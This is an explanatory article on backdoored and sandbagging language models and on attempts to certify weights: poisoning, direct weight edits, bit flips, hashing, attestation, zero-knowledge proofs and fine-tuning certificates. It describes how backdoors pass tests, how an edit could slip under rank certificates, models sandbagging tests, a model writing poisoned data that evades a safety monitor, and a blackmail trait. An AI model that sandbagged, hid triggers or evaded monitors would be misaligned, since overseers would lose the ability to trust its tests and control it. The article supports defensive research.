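# Can model weights be shown to resist deceptive modification?

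## Hidden changes to model weights and what resistance to them would mean

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, a long list of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Anyone who can change the weights can change what the program does, and some changes are very hard to notice. In a deceptive modification, the altered network passes the usual tests but behaves differently when a hidden condition holds, or it conceals an ability by doing badly in tests for it. Security researchers have studied this problem since at least 2017. It is more pressing now that people download weights from public sites, connect them to their files and passwords, and let the system act without supervision.

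Whether anyone can show that a set of weights is free of deceptive modification, or resists it, depends a good deal on what "resists" means. People use the word for at least six claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

### Weights and training

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. With inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$ a common version computes

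$$\text{output} = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b),$$

where $b$ is one more adjustable number. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give the example of an image model whose first layers pick out edges and whose deeper layers combine the edges into faces or objects. In a language model the last layer yields a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one.

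The weights start out as random numbers. A training program then feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one (the loss, $L$), and works out for each weight whether a slightly larger value would raise or lower the loss. It moves every weight a small step in the helpful direction:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

with $\eta$ setting the size of the step. In pre-training, the long first stage, developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months. Fine-tuning comes afterwards: further training on a smaller set of data, to make the model good at a particular job or better behaved. Some developers then let customers use the model only over the internet. Others publish the weights for download, and the result is an open-weight model.

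This procedure does not produce a description of what the network will do. A reviewer can read a conventional program's source code line by line, but a mid-sized language model has 13 billion numbers, few of which mean anything on their own.

### Backdoors, triggers and sandbagging

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input meets a condition, called the trigger, chosen by whoever planted it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. However, the company has built the model so that a tiny change to an application, say in the last digits of the amount requested, always produces an approval, and it can sell knowledge of the change to applicants.

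Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes the general case as a rule with two branches. Somewhat simplified, with $\theta$ for the weights, $x$ for the input, $a$ for what the model does and $T$ for a check that equals 1 when the trigger is present:

$$p_\theta(a \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid x) & \text{if } T(x) = 1,\\ p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid x) & \text{if } T(x) = 0. \end{cases}$$

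The trigger can be an odd string of characters, but it can also be two or three ordinary technical terms appearing together, a date, the name of a software tool, the content of a web page, or something that builds up over several turns of a conversation. In Matsuoka's full version, $T$ also depends on the model's stored memory and the software around it. Matsuoka therefore argues that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify the same model inside an agent, a system that lets the model use tools and take actions.

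Sandbagging means performing below one's ability in a test. It can work like a backdoor triggered by the test itself, so that the model performs poorly when the input resembles a test and shows its full ability otherwise. A test for dangerous skills would then fail to detect them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), testers could not reliably distinguish sandbagging models from honest ones.

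Some attacks look like backdoors from outside but leave the weights unchanged, and Matsuoka distinguishes them from backdoors. An attacker can store a dormant instruction in an agent's memory or in a plug-in, or put a command into an email that an unaltered model reads and obeys. The damage may be identical, but the remedies differ. A poisoned memory remains after the weights are replaced, and cleaning it does not repair a poisoned network.

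### How hidden behaviour gets into the weights

**Poisoned training data.** Large language models are trained largely on text from the public web, where anyone can post. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They found that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally without it, while 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the text, perhaps 0.1%.

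Gibberish is a mild payload, which the researchers chose because they could measure it during pre-training. In fine-tuning, they produced a more worrying one, compliance with harmful requests that the model otherwise refused, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. A related backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training the model on clean data. Estimates of how many poisoned examples would be needed for models with well over 13 billion weights are extrapolations.

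**Manipulated randomness.** Training uses random numbers, most obviously to set the starting weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, for two simple kinds of model, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor by manipulating only these numbers, while running the declared algorithm on the declared data. No efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor, provided certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The theorem does not cover large language models, but it shows that checking only the data and the program cannot guarantee that a model has no backdoor.

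**Direct editing.** An attacker who can write to the weight file needs no training data. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Microsoft researchers Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a working backdoor by editing only seven neurons. *Model Manipulation*, a short guide from the policy research institute RAND, lists compromised suppliers, insiders, stolen credentials and tampering during packaging for distribution as sources of such access. Matsuoka adds people who legitimately rework a published model, such as by merging it with another or compressing it to run on smaller machines. Many open-weight models are reworked by several such people before they reach users.

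**Memory faults while the model runs.** Computers hold weights as bits, and the effect of a wrong bit depends heavily on its position. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) explains that a common 32-bit format uses one bit for a number's sign, eight for its scale and 23 for its fine detail. If a weight is 0.5, flipping the sign bit makes it −0.5, flipping the last detail bit changes it by less than a ten-millionth, and flipping the top scale bit turns it into roughly $1.7 \times 10^{38}$.

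An attack called Rowhammer flips bits by accessing parts of a memory chip so often that neighbouring cells change. *GPUHammer*, work from the University of Toronto, applied this attack to the memory of a separate graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI models, and produced up to eight flips on an NVIDIA A6000. SecurityWeek reported that a single flip could cut an image model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. NVIDIA confirmed the findings and pointed customers to error-correcting memory. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* traces the drop to a flip in the bits that set the scale of one weight.

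Damage on that scale is sabotage and hardly deceptive, because any test would expose it. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, describes more selective faults, in which bit flips stop a language model from ending its answers. The attacker needs either physical access to the machine or a program running on it, which limits who can carry out the attack. But a fault in working memory leaves the file on disk unchanged, so someone who inspects only the file will find nothing wrong.

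**Training can unintentionally produce hidden behaviour, triggered by a condition nobody chose.** Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest ordinary. They then asked it questions unrelated to recipes. The model never gave a harmful or hostile answer to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when the remark was about a fishing trip. In another experiment, they mixed insecure computer code with harmless conversations. Without a cue, fewer than 0.4% of answers were bad, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. When an instruction asked for answers in the form of a piece of Python code, 22.3% were bad, even though insecure code made up only 20% of the data.

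The researchers included the bad examples on purpose, but nobody designed the fishing trip as a trigger, so by the definition above this is hidden conditional behaviour and not a backdoor. The distinction matters for defence because a search for a culprit or for signs of tampering with the file would find neither. Further training on good examples didn't fully fix the problem either. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conduct passed the standard questions but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled code.

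### Six claims that "resistant" can stand for

Someone who calls a set of weights resistant, secure or trustworthy may be claiming any of the following.

1. The weights in use are the ones the developer published.
2. They came out of the training that the developer declared, with the declared data, program and random numbers.
3. They contain no hidden behaviour.
4. A defender can remove any hidden behaviour without first finding it.
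5. Further training or editing cannot easily change how the model behaves. This is tamper resistance.
6. Harm stays within a stated limit whatever the weights contain.

Neither an exact match with the published weights nor an honest training record establishes that a model has no hidden behaviour. The published weights may already contain a backdoor, and a model trained exactly as declared can still learn one from 250 documents that the developer collected in good faith. Both kinds of evidence do narrow down who could have put the hidden behaviour there and when.

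Most people take resistance to mean the absence of hidden behaviour, which is the hardest of the six to define because someone has to specify what counts as hidden. For the loan model, one could require that no small change to an application reverses the decision. Nobody has a comparable requirement that covers everything a model does when it writes software and answers letters.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a hidden change to a model's weights without detecting it. Whether this works depends on the pattern of correct answers for the model's task, not on how cleverly the attacker built the model.

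Tamper resistance has a different aim, which is to protect a model against changes by the people who receive it. It can conflict with the other aims, because weights that withstand retraining may also withstand the retraining meant to remove a backdoor.

Operators can limit the harm a modified model does without knowing anything about its weights. The survey of latency attacks describes a model whose altered weights keep it from ever ending an answer, but outside software can still stop it by enforcing a maximum length. Matsuoka makes the same point about data theft: a model on a machine without a network connection cannot send data anywhere, even if its weights make it try. Each of these controls limits only the harm that passes through it, so removing the network connection does not prevent a wrong loan decision.

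### What a guarantee consists of

A guarantee is a proved statement. To be usable, it must specify the property that holds, the inputs it holds for, the attacker it holds against, the assumptions behind the proof, and the procedure for checking it. Changing any of these produces a different guarantee, sometimes a much weaker one.

In the loan example, the property might be that changing the requested amount by less than one dollar never alters the decision. The range might be all possible applications, or only the thousand in the bank's files. The attacker might be an applicant, or the company that trained the model. The proof might assume exact arithmetic, which real computers do not perform. The check might require all the weights, which the company may refuse to hand over.

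Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that whether a backdoor can be detected depends on the detector's access to the model, so a claim that a backdoor is "undetectable" is incomplete unless it specifies that access. A detector with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and read the outputs, while one with white-box access can read all the weights and internal values. The researchers' construction against black-box detectors works for any model, but they proved their white-box results only for particular training methods.

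The same parts help find the gap in a promise. Suppose a training company supplies a mathematical proof that it ran the declared algorithm on the declared data. The property is faithful execution, and the attacker is the company itself. If the proof takes the company's random numbers as given, the manipulation described above still passes the check. The bank has to supply the random numbers itself or require some evidence that they were chosen at random.

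### Why passing tests is not enough

Consider a trigger that fixes 40 bits of the input, about the information in five typed characters at a set position. A tester who does not know the trigger sends inputs made of random bits. Each has a chance of $2^{-40}$ of matching, or one in 1.1 trillion. The chance of at least one match in $n$ tests is

$$1 - (1 - 2^{-40})^n \approx n \cdot 2^{-40},$$

which for a million tests is about $9 \times 10^{-7}$, roughly one in a million. To have even odds of a hit the tester would need some 760 billion tests. At a thousand per second that takes 24 years.

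These odds depend on the set-up. If the five-character trigger works anywhere in a thousand-character text, each input gives the tester nearly a thousand chances, and a million tests have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it. But each additional bit in the trigger halves the tester's chances, so the attacker can cancel that gain by adding ten bits, which takes almost no effort. Real prompts also aren't random bits, so a trigger made of common words might turn up by accident, while a meaningless string might never appear. When Souly and colleagues gave their backdoored models strings that resembled the trigger, the models mostly behaved normally, so a tester would get no sign of being close.

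Clean tests do prove something, and statisticians can say how much. If a model fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs, $n$ independent tests all come out clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives $n \ln(1-p) \approx -3$, and since $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ for small $p$,

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ clean tests, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Doctors use this rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has shown, though *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no events does not establish that a treatment cannot cause them. Engineers use a similar method called zero-failure testing, which *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies to machine learning. For AI safety tests, Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that ruling out a harm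 rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 clean prompts.

That is easy to do, and Kaur concludes that existing collections of test prompts are adequate for common kinds of harm. Rare failures are harder to rule out. For some pairings of model and question type, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) recorded no failures in 100,000 evaluations. If those were independent random draws, the rule still allows a failure rate as high as three in 100,000, three times what "five nines" (99.999% reliability) permits. Published safety claims often fail to meet much lower standards. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi re-examined evaluations that had reported that a dangerous ability was absent, and found that several widely cited ones had too few tests to support the accompanying policy claims.

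The rule covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, and for backdoors this is a bigger problem than the size of $n$. With the 40-bit trigger, a million tests without a failure bound the failure rate at three in a million. That bound is correct, since the true rate on random inputs is about one in a trillion. But it is irrelevant to the danger, because the person who planted the trigger will send inputs that contain it, and on those the model fails nearly every time.

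The fish recipes show the same thing on a small scale, without an attacker. A hundred clean answers to each of eight standard questions, 800 in all, would put the rate of bad answers to those questions below 0.4%. The fishing-trip version was not one of the eight, and its rate of bad answers was more than twenty times higher.

Sandbagging also damages the calculation by making the tests less independent. Kaur points out that if a model recognises it is being tested and adopts one policy throughout, a thousand clean answers may amount to little more than one observation of that policy.

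More tests of the same kind would therefore add little. Kaur's analysis suggests looking instead for tests that safe and unsafe models would pass at very different rates. If a model answers 520 prompts without harm, that result is 0.77 times as likely at a harm rate of one in 1,000 as at one in 2,000, so it is only weak evidence for the lower rate. If a procedure exposes 90% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, a single clean result is nine times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. Matching that evidence with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 clean answers. Random inputs cannot provide such a test for a 40-bit trigger, because the altered and honest weights give the same answer to practically all of them.

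## Checking which weights are running and how they were produced

Behavioural tests reveal little about a well-chosen trigger, so a cautious buyer may also want to check whether the model file is the one the developer published, whether the machine is running it, and whether it came from the training the developer describes. Cryptographic checks can provide far firmer evidence on these points than tests can provide about behaviour, but each result applies only to the thing checked, at the time of the check.

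### From the published file to the running model

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes whether the input is a single character or 800 gigabytes of weights. Changing one bit of the input gives an unrelated result. If a developer publishes the hash of a weight file, anyone who downloads the file can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one.

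The comparison relies on collision resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible files than 32-byte strings. But with an ideal hash function of this length, finding one takes about $2^{128}$ attempts, or some eleven million years at a trillion trillion attempts per second. An outsider who wants to match one particular honest file needs about $2^{256}$ attempts. Nobody has proved that SHA-256 is this hard to attack, and confidence in it comes from two decades of failed attacks.

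A hash on a download page gives little protection if the attacker can edit the page. Publishers therefore list all their files and hashes in a manifest and sign it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved exactly this list. Someone who steals the key, or an employee who is allowed to use it, can also produce a valid signature for altered weights.

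In a November 2026 conference talk, the security researcher Das (2026) pointed out that three signing and inventory tools for AI models (OpenSSF Model Signing, CycloneDX and Hugging Face's signed model cards) establish who published a model but not what its weights contain. Das's team built an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for a Cisco model that security analysts use. The adapter takes up 136 kilobytes, responds only to a hidden trigger phrase, and passes a byte-for-byte hash comparison. A correctly working hash function can miss the adapter only if the extra weights are outside the files compared or were already present when someone computed the reference hash.

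The manifest therefore has to list everything that affects the output. Some newer models keep part of what they have learned in large look-up tables, which a developer can store and ship separately from the main network. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BADENGRAM*, confined a backdoor to the memory component of an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, by changing 0.019% of its weights. The altered models complied with 47.8% of the harmful requests in one standard collection and 64.0% in another when the trigger was present, compared with 0.9% and 0.0% when it was absent. A check of the main weights alone would have missed the backdoor, because the rest of the network was unchanged. This model stores its memory component in the same files as everything else, so a hash over all of them would have changed. The researchers also supply a program that detects the tampering before the model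 loads.

A check at download cannot detect whether someone replaces the file later, so operators can repeat the check whenever a server loads the model. Das recommends connecting these loading events to the company's ordinary alarm system. But the checking program runs on the server itself, so an attacker who controls the operating system can make it report a match while the server loads different weights. A remote customer has to trust the operator's report.

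Hardware attestation can give a remote customer evidence of which weights are running, without relying on the operator's honesty. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an area whose program and memory the rest of the machine cannot alter, even if an attacker has taken over the operating system. When a program starts there, the hardware hashes it and signs the result with a key built into the chip. The customer checks that signature against the manufacturer's certificate. If the program hashes the weights and loads them only if they match the published ones, the signature is also evidence that the published model is running.

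The customer now depends on the chip maker, on the secrecy of the chip's key, and on the enclave having no flaws. An appendix to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that reliable digital verification usually requires examining the whole stack of hardware and software, because a compromised lower layer can falsify what the layers above it report. Harack and colleagues expect that states could verify compliance with rules about computation in data centres within a few years if they make a serious effort to build and install special hardware for it.

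Enclaves also tend to be small and slow. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that training even a modest image model entirely inside an enclave took 211 seconds, compared with 7 seconds outside. Enclaves for graphics processors are appearing, but support is uneven across types of AI chip.

Even if the hash matches, the signature is valid, and the enclave has loaded the right bytes, a Rowhammer-type memory fault can change a weight afterwards, because the measurement describes the memory only at the moment of loading. Rehashing the weights at intervals shortens how long such a fault can go unnoticed. None of these checks detects hidden behaviour that was in the weights before the publisher signed them.

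### Proofs that an output came from particular weights

A company that sells access to a secret model can't let customers hash its weights. It can instead publish a commitment, which works like a hash with random data mixed in. The commitment reveals nothing about the weights, but the company cannot later pass off different weights as the ones it committed to. With each answer, it can then supply a zero-knowledge proof of a statement such as "the committed weights turn this question into this answer". Without trusting any chip, a customer could use such proofs to catch a company that swaps in a cheaper model or serves altered weights to selected customers.

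To build the proof, the company writes the network's whole calculation as a very large system of equations and proves that all of them hold. Jin and colleagues estimate that such proofs take thousands of times as much computation as running the model. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, surveys the field and describes two proof systems from 2024. One needed about an hour for a version of GPT-2 with 81 million weights, and the other handled 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes.

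There is also a mismatch in the arithmetic. Graphics processors use floating-point numbers, which they round after each operation, so the order of operations affects the result. In the common 32-bit format,

$$(10^8 + 1) - 10^8 = 0, \qquad (10^8 - 10^8) + 1 = 1,$$

because neighbouring numbers near $10^8$ are 8 apart and the added 1 disappears. The proof systems need exact arithmetic, so they first convert the model to fixed-point numbers. What they prove is then a statement about a close relative of the calculation that the chips performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this acceptable for checking answers but not for checking training, where the aim is to establish that specific operations took place.

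These proofs also have gaps unrelated to arithmetic. Each proof covers one answer, so a company that proves only a sample of its answers must not know in advance which ones the customer will pick. The proof doesn't cover software that rewrites the question before the model runs or acts on the answer afterwards, unless the statement being proved includes that software. If the committed weights contain a backdoor, the company can still validly prove that a harmful answer triggered by the backdoor came from those weights.

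### Recomputing parts of a training run

Evidence about how the weights were produced matters more if they may have been bad from the start. The obvious check is to repeat the training and compare the results, but that doubles the computation and requires access to the weights. AFTUNE, a system published by Jin and colleagues in March 2026, reduces the work by repeating only small parts of the training. It is designed for a customer who pays a cloud company to fine-tune a secret model on the customer's data.

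The system divides the training run into a grid of blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers for a few consecutive steps. During training, the company stores the numbers that cross the edges of every block and sends the customer hashes of them. Later the customer picks some blocks. For each one, an enclave on the company's premises loads the stored numbers, checks them against the hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results. Neighbouring blocks share an edge, so if all the blocks are correct, the whole run is correct. The company can safely compute the hashes itself because it has to send them before it knows which blocks the customer will pick.

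Different chips round differently, so the results rarely agree to the last digit. The enclave accepts a block if the relative error

$$\frac{\lVert \text{recomputed} - \text{recorded} \rVert}{\lVert \text{recorded} \rVert}$$

stays below a threshold, and an attacker could try to hide inside that tolerance. Jin and colleagues tried to do so in two ways. When they altered the weights during training, a working backdoor required changes orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors. When they altered the internal values from which a finished model computes an answer, they found a real weakness: in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, many successful alterations were about as small as ordinary rounding errors. Using 32-bit numbers shrank those errors by three to four orders of magnitude and removed the overlap. These are measurements of particular attacks. No theorem sets a minimum size for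 a harmful change, and a better attack might need a smaller one.

For Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, the record-keeping lengthened training by 11% to 28%, depending on block size, and produced 179 to 304 gigabytes of records for every 2,048 training examples.

How much the customer learns depends on how many blocks an attack has to touch. If the company tampers with $k$ blocks and the customer checks a randomly chosen fraction $\pi$ of all blocks, the chance of catching at least one is about

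$$P \approx 1 - (1-\pi)^k.$$

The researchers calculated these probabilities for Llama-3.1-8B, with 2,048 training examples and blocks of four layers and eight steps:

| What the company does | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half of the training steps | 5% | 99.3% |
| Replaces all layers at one step | 20% | 87.3% |
| Poisons 10% of the examples | 20% | 35.9% |
| Poisons 10% of the examples | 10%, only those that take in data | 97.8% |
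| Alters 10% of the weights at one step | 50% | 50.0% |

AFTUNE is therefore good at catching a company that does less work than it claims, but much weaker against a narrow edit. An attacker who edits a few neurons in one layer at one step changes only one block, so $k = 1$ and the formula reduces to $P = \pi$. A customer who wants a 95% chance of finding that edit must check 95% of the blocks. Jin and colleagues say that very cautious customers can check every block, which makes detection certain as long as the edit exceeds the tolerance and the enclave is sound.

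The system takes the base model's published hash and the customer's data as given, so the audit cannot reveal a problem in either.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Using an enclave requires trusting the firm that made the chip, which is awkward for rival states that want to check each other's compliance with a treaty. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed an alternative in June 2026. Earlier zero-knowledge systems had proved only fragments of training. One took about 250 seconds to prove a single step of a lightweight form of fine-tuning on a 13-billion-weight model. A previous estimate put the overhead of proving a full frontier training run at around 500,000 times the resources used by the run itself.

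The proposed design saves most of that by not repeating the training inside the proof. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the model and procedure. During training, the processors hash selected internal values in every layer at every step and arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree. The tree's top hash commits the developer to all the values below it, and the developer can later reveal any one of them with a short proof that it belongs to the tree. Meanwhile, an auditor's device on the cables between the computers hashes the traffic. Without this independent check, the developer could invent a consistent record of a training run that never took place.

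The auditor can then challenge any step. The developer reruns that step on its own processors and proves that randomly selected results are correct, down to the rounding of the 16- and 32-bit numbers the chips use. The proof therefore covers the actual calculation rather than a fixed-point substitute.

For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the researchers project an overhead of 2% to 10%, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. Most of this comes from making the calculation exactly repeatable, since processors normally add numbers in whatever order is fastest. That part of the estimate is based on measurements of a 7-billion-weight model running on eight processors. The researchers expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months and list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each weight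 should change, for a model with at least a million weights. They write that nobody has demonstrated such a proof, presumably meaning one in the chips' own arithmetic, since the earlier fixed-point systems did cover backpropagation. If such a proof is infeasible, the whole protocol needs a new design.

The design covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It does not yet cover models that activate a different subset of their weights for each token, reinforcement learning after pre-training, or runs spread across several data centres. The researchers acknowledge that the leading developers increasingly rely on the first two, so in 2026 such a proof would leave out a good part of how the best models are produced.

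Sampling also limits what the proofs can detect. With 4,605 randomly chosen entries, the auditor has all but certainty of noticing an error that affects at least 1% of a result. Now suppose that the developer secretly edits seven neurons in a layer of 50,000 between two steps. This affects 0.014% of the entries in the layer's weight matrices. If the auditor samples the weight update in the same way, the chance of noticing is

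$$1 - (1 - 0.00014)^{4605} \approx 0.48,$$

and only if the auditor happens to examine that matrix at that step. Afterwards training continues from the edited weights, and every later step is correct.

The developer also chooses the starting weights and the random seed itself, so a backdoor planted through the randomness of training would pass.

### Certificates that fine-tuning changed little

Often a customer trusts the base model and worries only about the people who adapted it. For this case Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, constructed proofs that the new weights differ from the old ones only within a stated limit. The proofs reveal neither set of weights. If $W_0$ is a weight matrix of the base model, $W^*$ its fine-tuned version and $\Delta = W^* - W_0$ the change, the limit can take three forms:

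- a norm bound, $\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \Delta_{ij}^2} \le \varepsilon$, which limits the total size of the change;
- a rank bound, $\operatorname{rank}(\Delta) \le r$, which means that $\Delta$ is a sum of at most $r$ matrices, each the product of one column of numbers and one row;
- a sparsity bound, under which at most $k$ entries of $\Delta$ differ from zero.

The rank bound suits a popular, cheap method of fine-tuning called LoRA, which makes only low-rank changes. Its proof uses a neat piece of algebra. The fine-tuner encodes the matrix as a polynomial, $P_\Delta(x,y) = \sum_{i,j} \Delta_{ij}x^iy^j$, and if the rank is at most $r$, this polynomial splits into

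$$P_\Delta(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{r} f_k(x)\,g_k(y).$$

The fine-tuner commits to both sides, and the verifier then compares them at one random point. Two different polynomials agree at very few points, so for matrices of up to 4,096 by 4,096 entries, a false claim passes with probability below $2^{-243}$. In 500 trials, Shang and colleagues claimed that a change of rank 16 had rank 8, and the check rejected the claim every time. For a fine-tuned GPT-2 with 124 million weights, the combined proof took about six minutes to produce, occupied 1.7 megabytes and took 10.5 milliseconds to verify. A plain hash would be much smaller, but any change to the weights alters it, so it cannot distinguish permitted changes from forbidden ones.

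The norm certificate provides a weaker guarantee than its theorem states. The verifier gives every entry of the update $\Delta$ a random plus or minus sign, adds them all up, repeats this $m$ times, and accepts if no total exceeds $\varepsilon\sqrt{2\ln(2m/\delta)}$, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error. With the paper's values of $m = 40$ and $\delta = 0.005$, this threshold is $4.4\varepsilon$. According to the theorem, an update that passes has a norm of at most about $1.35\varepsilon$, except with probability $\delta$. But an update that changes a single weight by $4\varepsilon$ has a norm of $4\varepsilon$ and always passes, because every total is plus or minus $4\varepsilon$. The proof uses an upper bound on the chance of a large total where it needs a lower bound. This error matters for backdoors because an attacker who edits a few neurons concentrates the change in a few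 places.

Even a flawless certificate leaves room for such an edit. Neither Shang and colleagues nor the Microsoft researchers who planted a backdoor by editing seven neurons draw this conclusion, but it follows from putting their two results together. In an ordinary layer, each neuron has one row in the matrix of incoming weights and one column in the matrix of outgoing weights. Editing seven neurons in that layer therefore changes at most seven rows of one matrix and seven columns of the other. A matrix whose non-zero entries all lie in seven rows is a sum of seven column-times-row products:

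$$\Delta_{\text{in}} = \sum_{k=1}^{7} e_{i_k} d_k^{\top}, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(\Delta_{\text{in}}) \le 7,$$

where $e_{i_k}$ is a column with a single 1 that marks the position of neuron $i_k$, and $d_k$ lists the changes to its incoming weights. The same holds for the outgoing weights with rows and columns exchanged. If the seven neurons are spread over several layers, the rank of each change is lower still.

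The edit alone would pass a rank limit of 8 on these matrices. If honest fine-tuning already uses the full rank of 8, the combined change can reach rank 15, and the certificate would fail. The attacker can avoid this by reducing the honest part to as low as rank 1, or hope for a policy that allows rank 16.

The other limits can also leave room for such an edit. A feed-forward matrix in the smallest GPT-2 has about 2.36 million entries, and editing seven neurons would change 5,376 of them, or 0.23%. A sparsity limit of 200 entries, which Shang and colleagues applied to a different part of the model, would exclude this edit, but a limit of 1% of the entries would allow it. Their norm limit for the feed-forward matrices was 3.0. Taken at face value, it allows all 5,376 entries to change if the typical change is below 0.041. Whether changes that small can carry a backdoor would have to be tested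 on the model in question.

A strict policy can still be useful. A customer might require the feed-forward matrices to stay unchanged and permit low-rank changes only in certain other matrices, which would at least limit which weights an attacker can change. Shang and colleagues stress that their method limits how weights change, not how a model behaves, and they recommend combining it with behavioural tests.

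*ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) brings a certificate somewhat closer to behaviour. Many safety monitors read only part of a model's internal state. Such a monitor applies a matrix $M$ to the internal state $x$ and receives only $Mx$, so it cannot detect any change to $x$ that $M$ maps to zero. For GPT-2 and one kind of monitor, 640 of the state's 768 dimensions are invisible in this way, and an adapter could read its trigger from them. Dahlem and Vieira could not separate honest adapters from backdoored ones by measuring how much each used the invisible dimensions, because ordinary fine-tuning uses them too.

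The publisher therefore builds the adapter so that it cannot read those dimensions. The adapter's change to the model is a product $BA$, in which $A$ determines what the adapter reads. The publisher constructs $A = CM$ for some matrix $C$ and proves this equation without revealing $A$ or $C$. If $Mx = 0$, then $BAx = BCMx = 0$, so nothing in the invisible dimensions can affect what the adapter does. Each proof took between 6 and 48 seconds to produce. In tests on a model with half a billion weights, the restriction made the adapters only slightly less useful.

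This rules out one precisely defined place to hide a backdoor, whatever the publisher intends. A backdoor's trigger could still lie in the dimensions that are monitored, and protection against it depends on how good the monitor is. The guarantee covers only the adapter, not the base model, and it fails if a compromised server loads something else.

### Faithful training on data that passed inspection

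Even if the developer proves exactly which starting weights, program, steps and dataset the run used, the dataset itself could teach hidden behaviour. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose letting a developer prove that a public classifier, which sorts texts into acceptable and suspicious, flags no more than a certain share of the training data. The value of that proof depends on whether data that pass such a screen are safe to train on.

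In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic had a Claude model write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it pursues or endorses harmful aims. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production, and Claude could practise against that monitor. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favoured the attacker, since real attackers may not have the monitor to practise on, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defences. But a certificate would give real attackers the same chance to practise, because outsiders can check a claim about a classifier only if the classifier is public.

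Filtering can also fail when nobody is trying to defeat it. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits that Google's Gemini had picked up from fine-tuning on answers written by another model. The traits included confusion about dates and a readiness to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed these two traits, but deleting the same prompts from the data did not. The traits evidently also came from examples that looked harmless, which Engels and Nanda could not identify.

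In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) created a backdoor by adding clean data to poisoned data that had little or no effect alone. This is the most awkward result for anyone who wants to certify data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model on 5,000 lists of numbers. A user named Michael had requested all the lists, and a copy of the model had written them under instructions to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists requested by other users, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

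Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples teach the model to connect the hidden trait with the name. In the poisoned data, the name and the task always occur together, so training has no reason to connect the trait with the name rather than the task. The clean examples contain the same task without the name or the trait, which leaves the name as the best predictor of the trait. As evidence, they found that the effect disappeared when they removed the name from the poisoned examples, and was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones.

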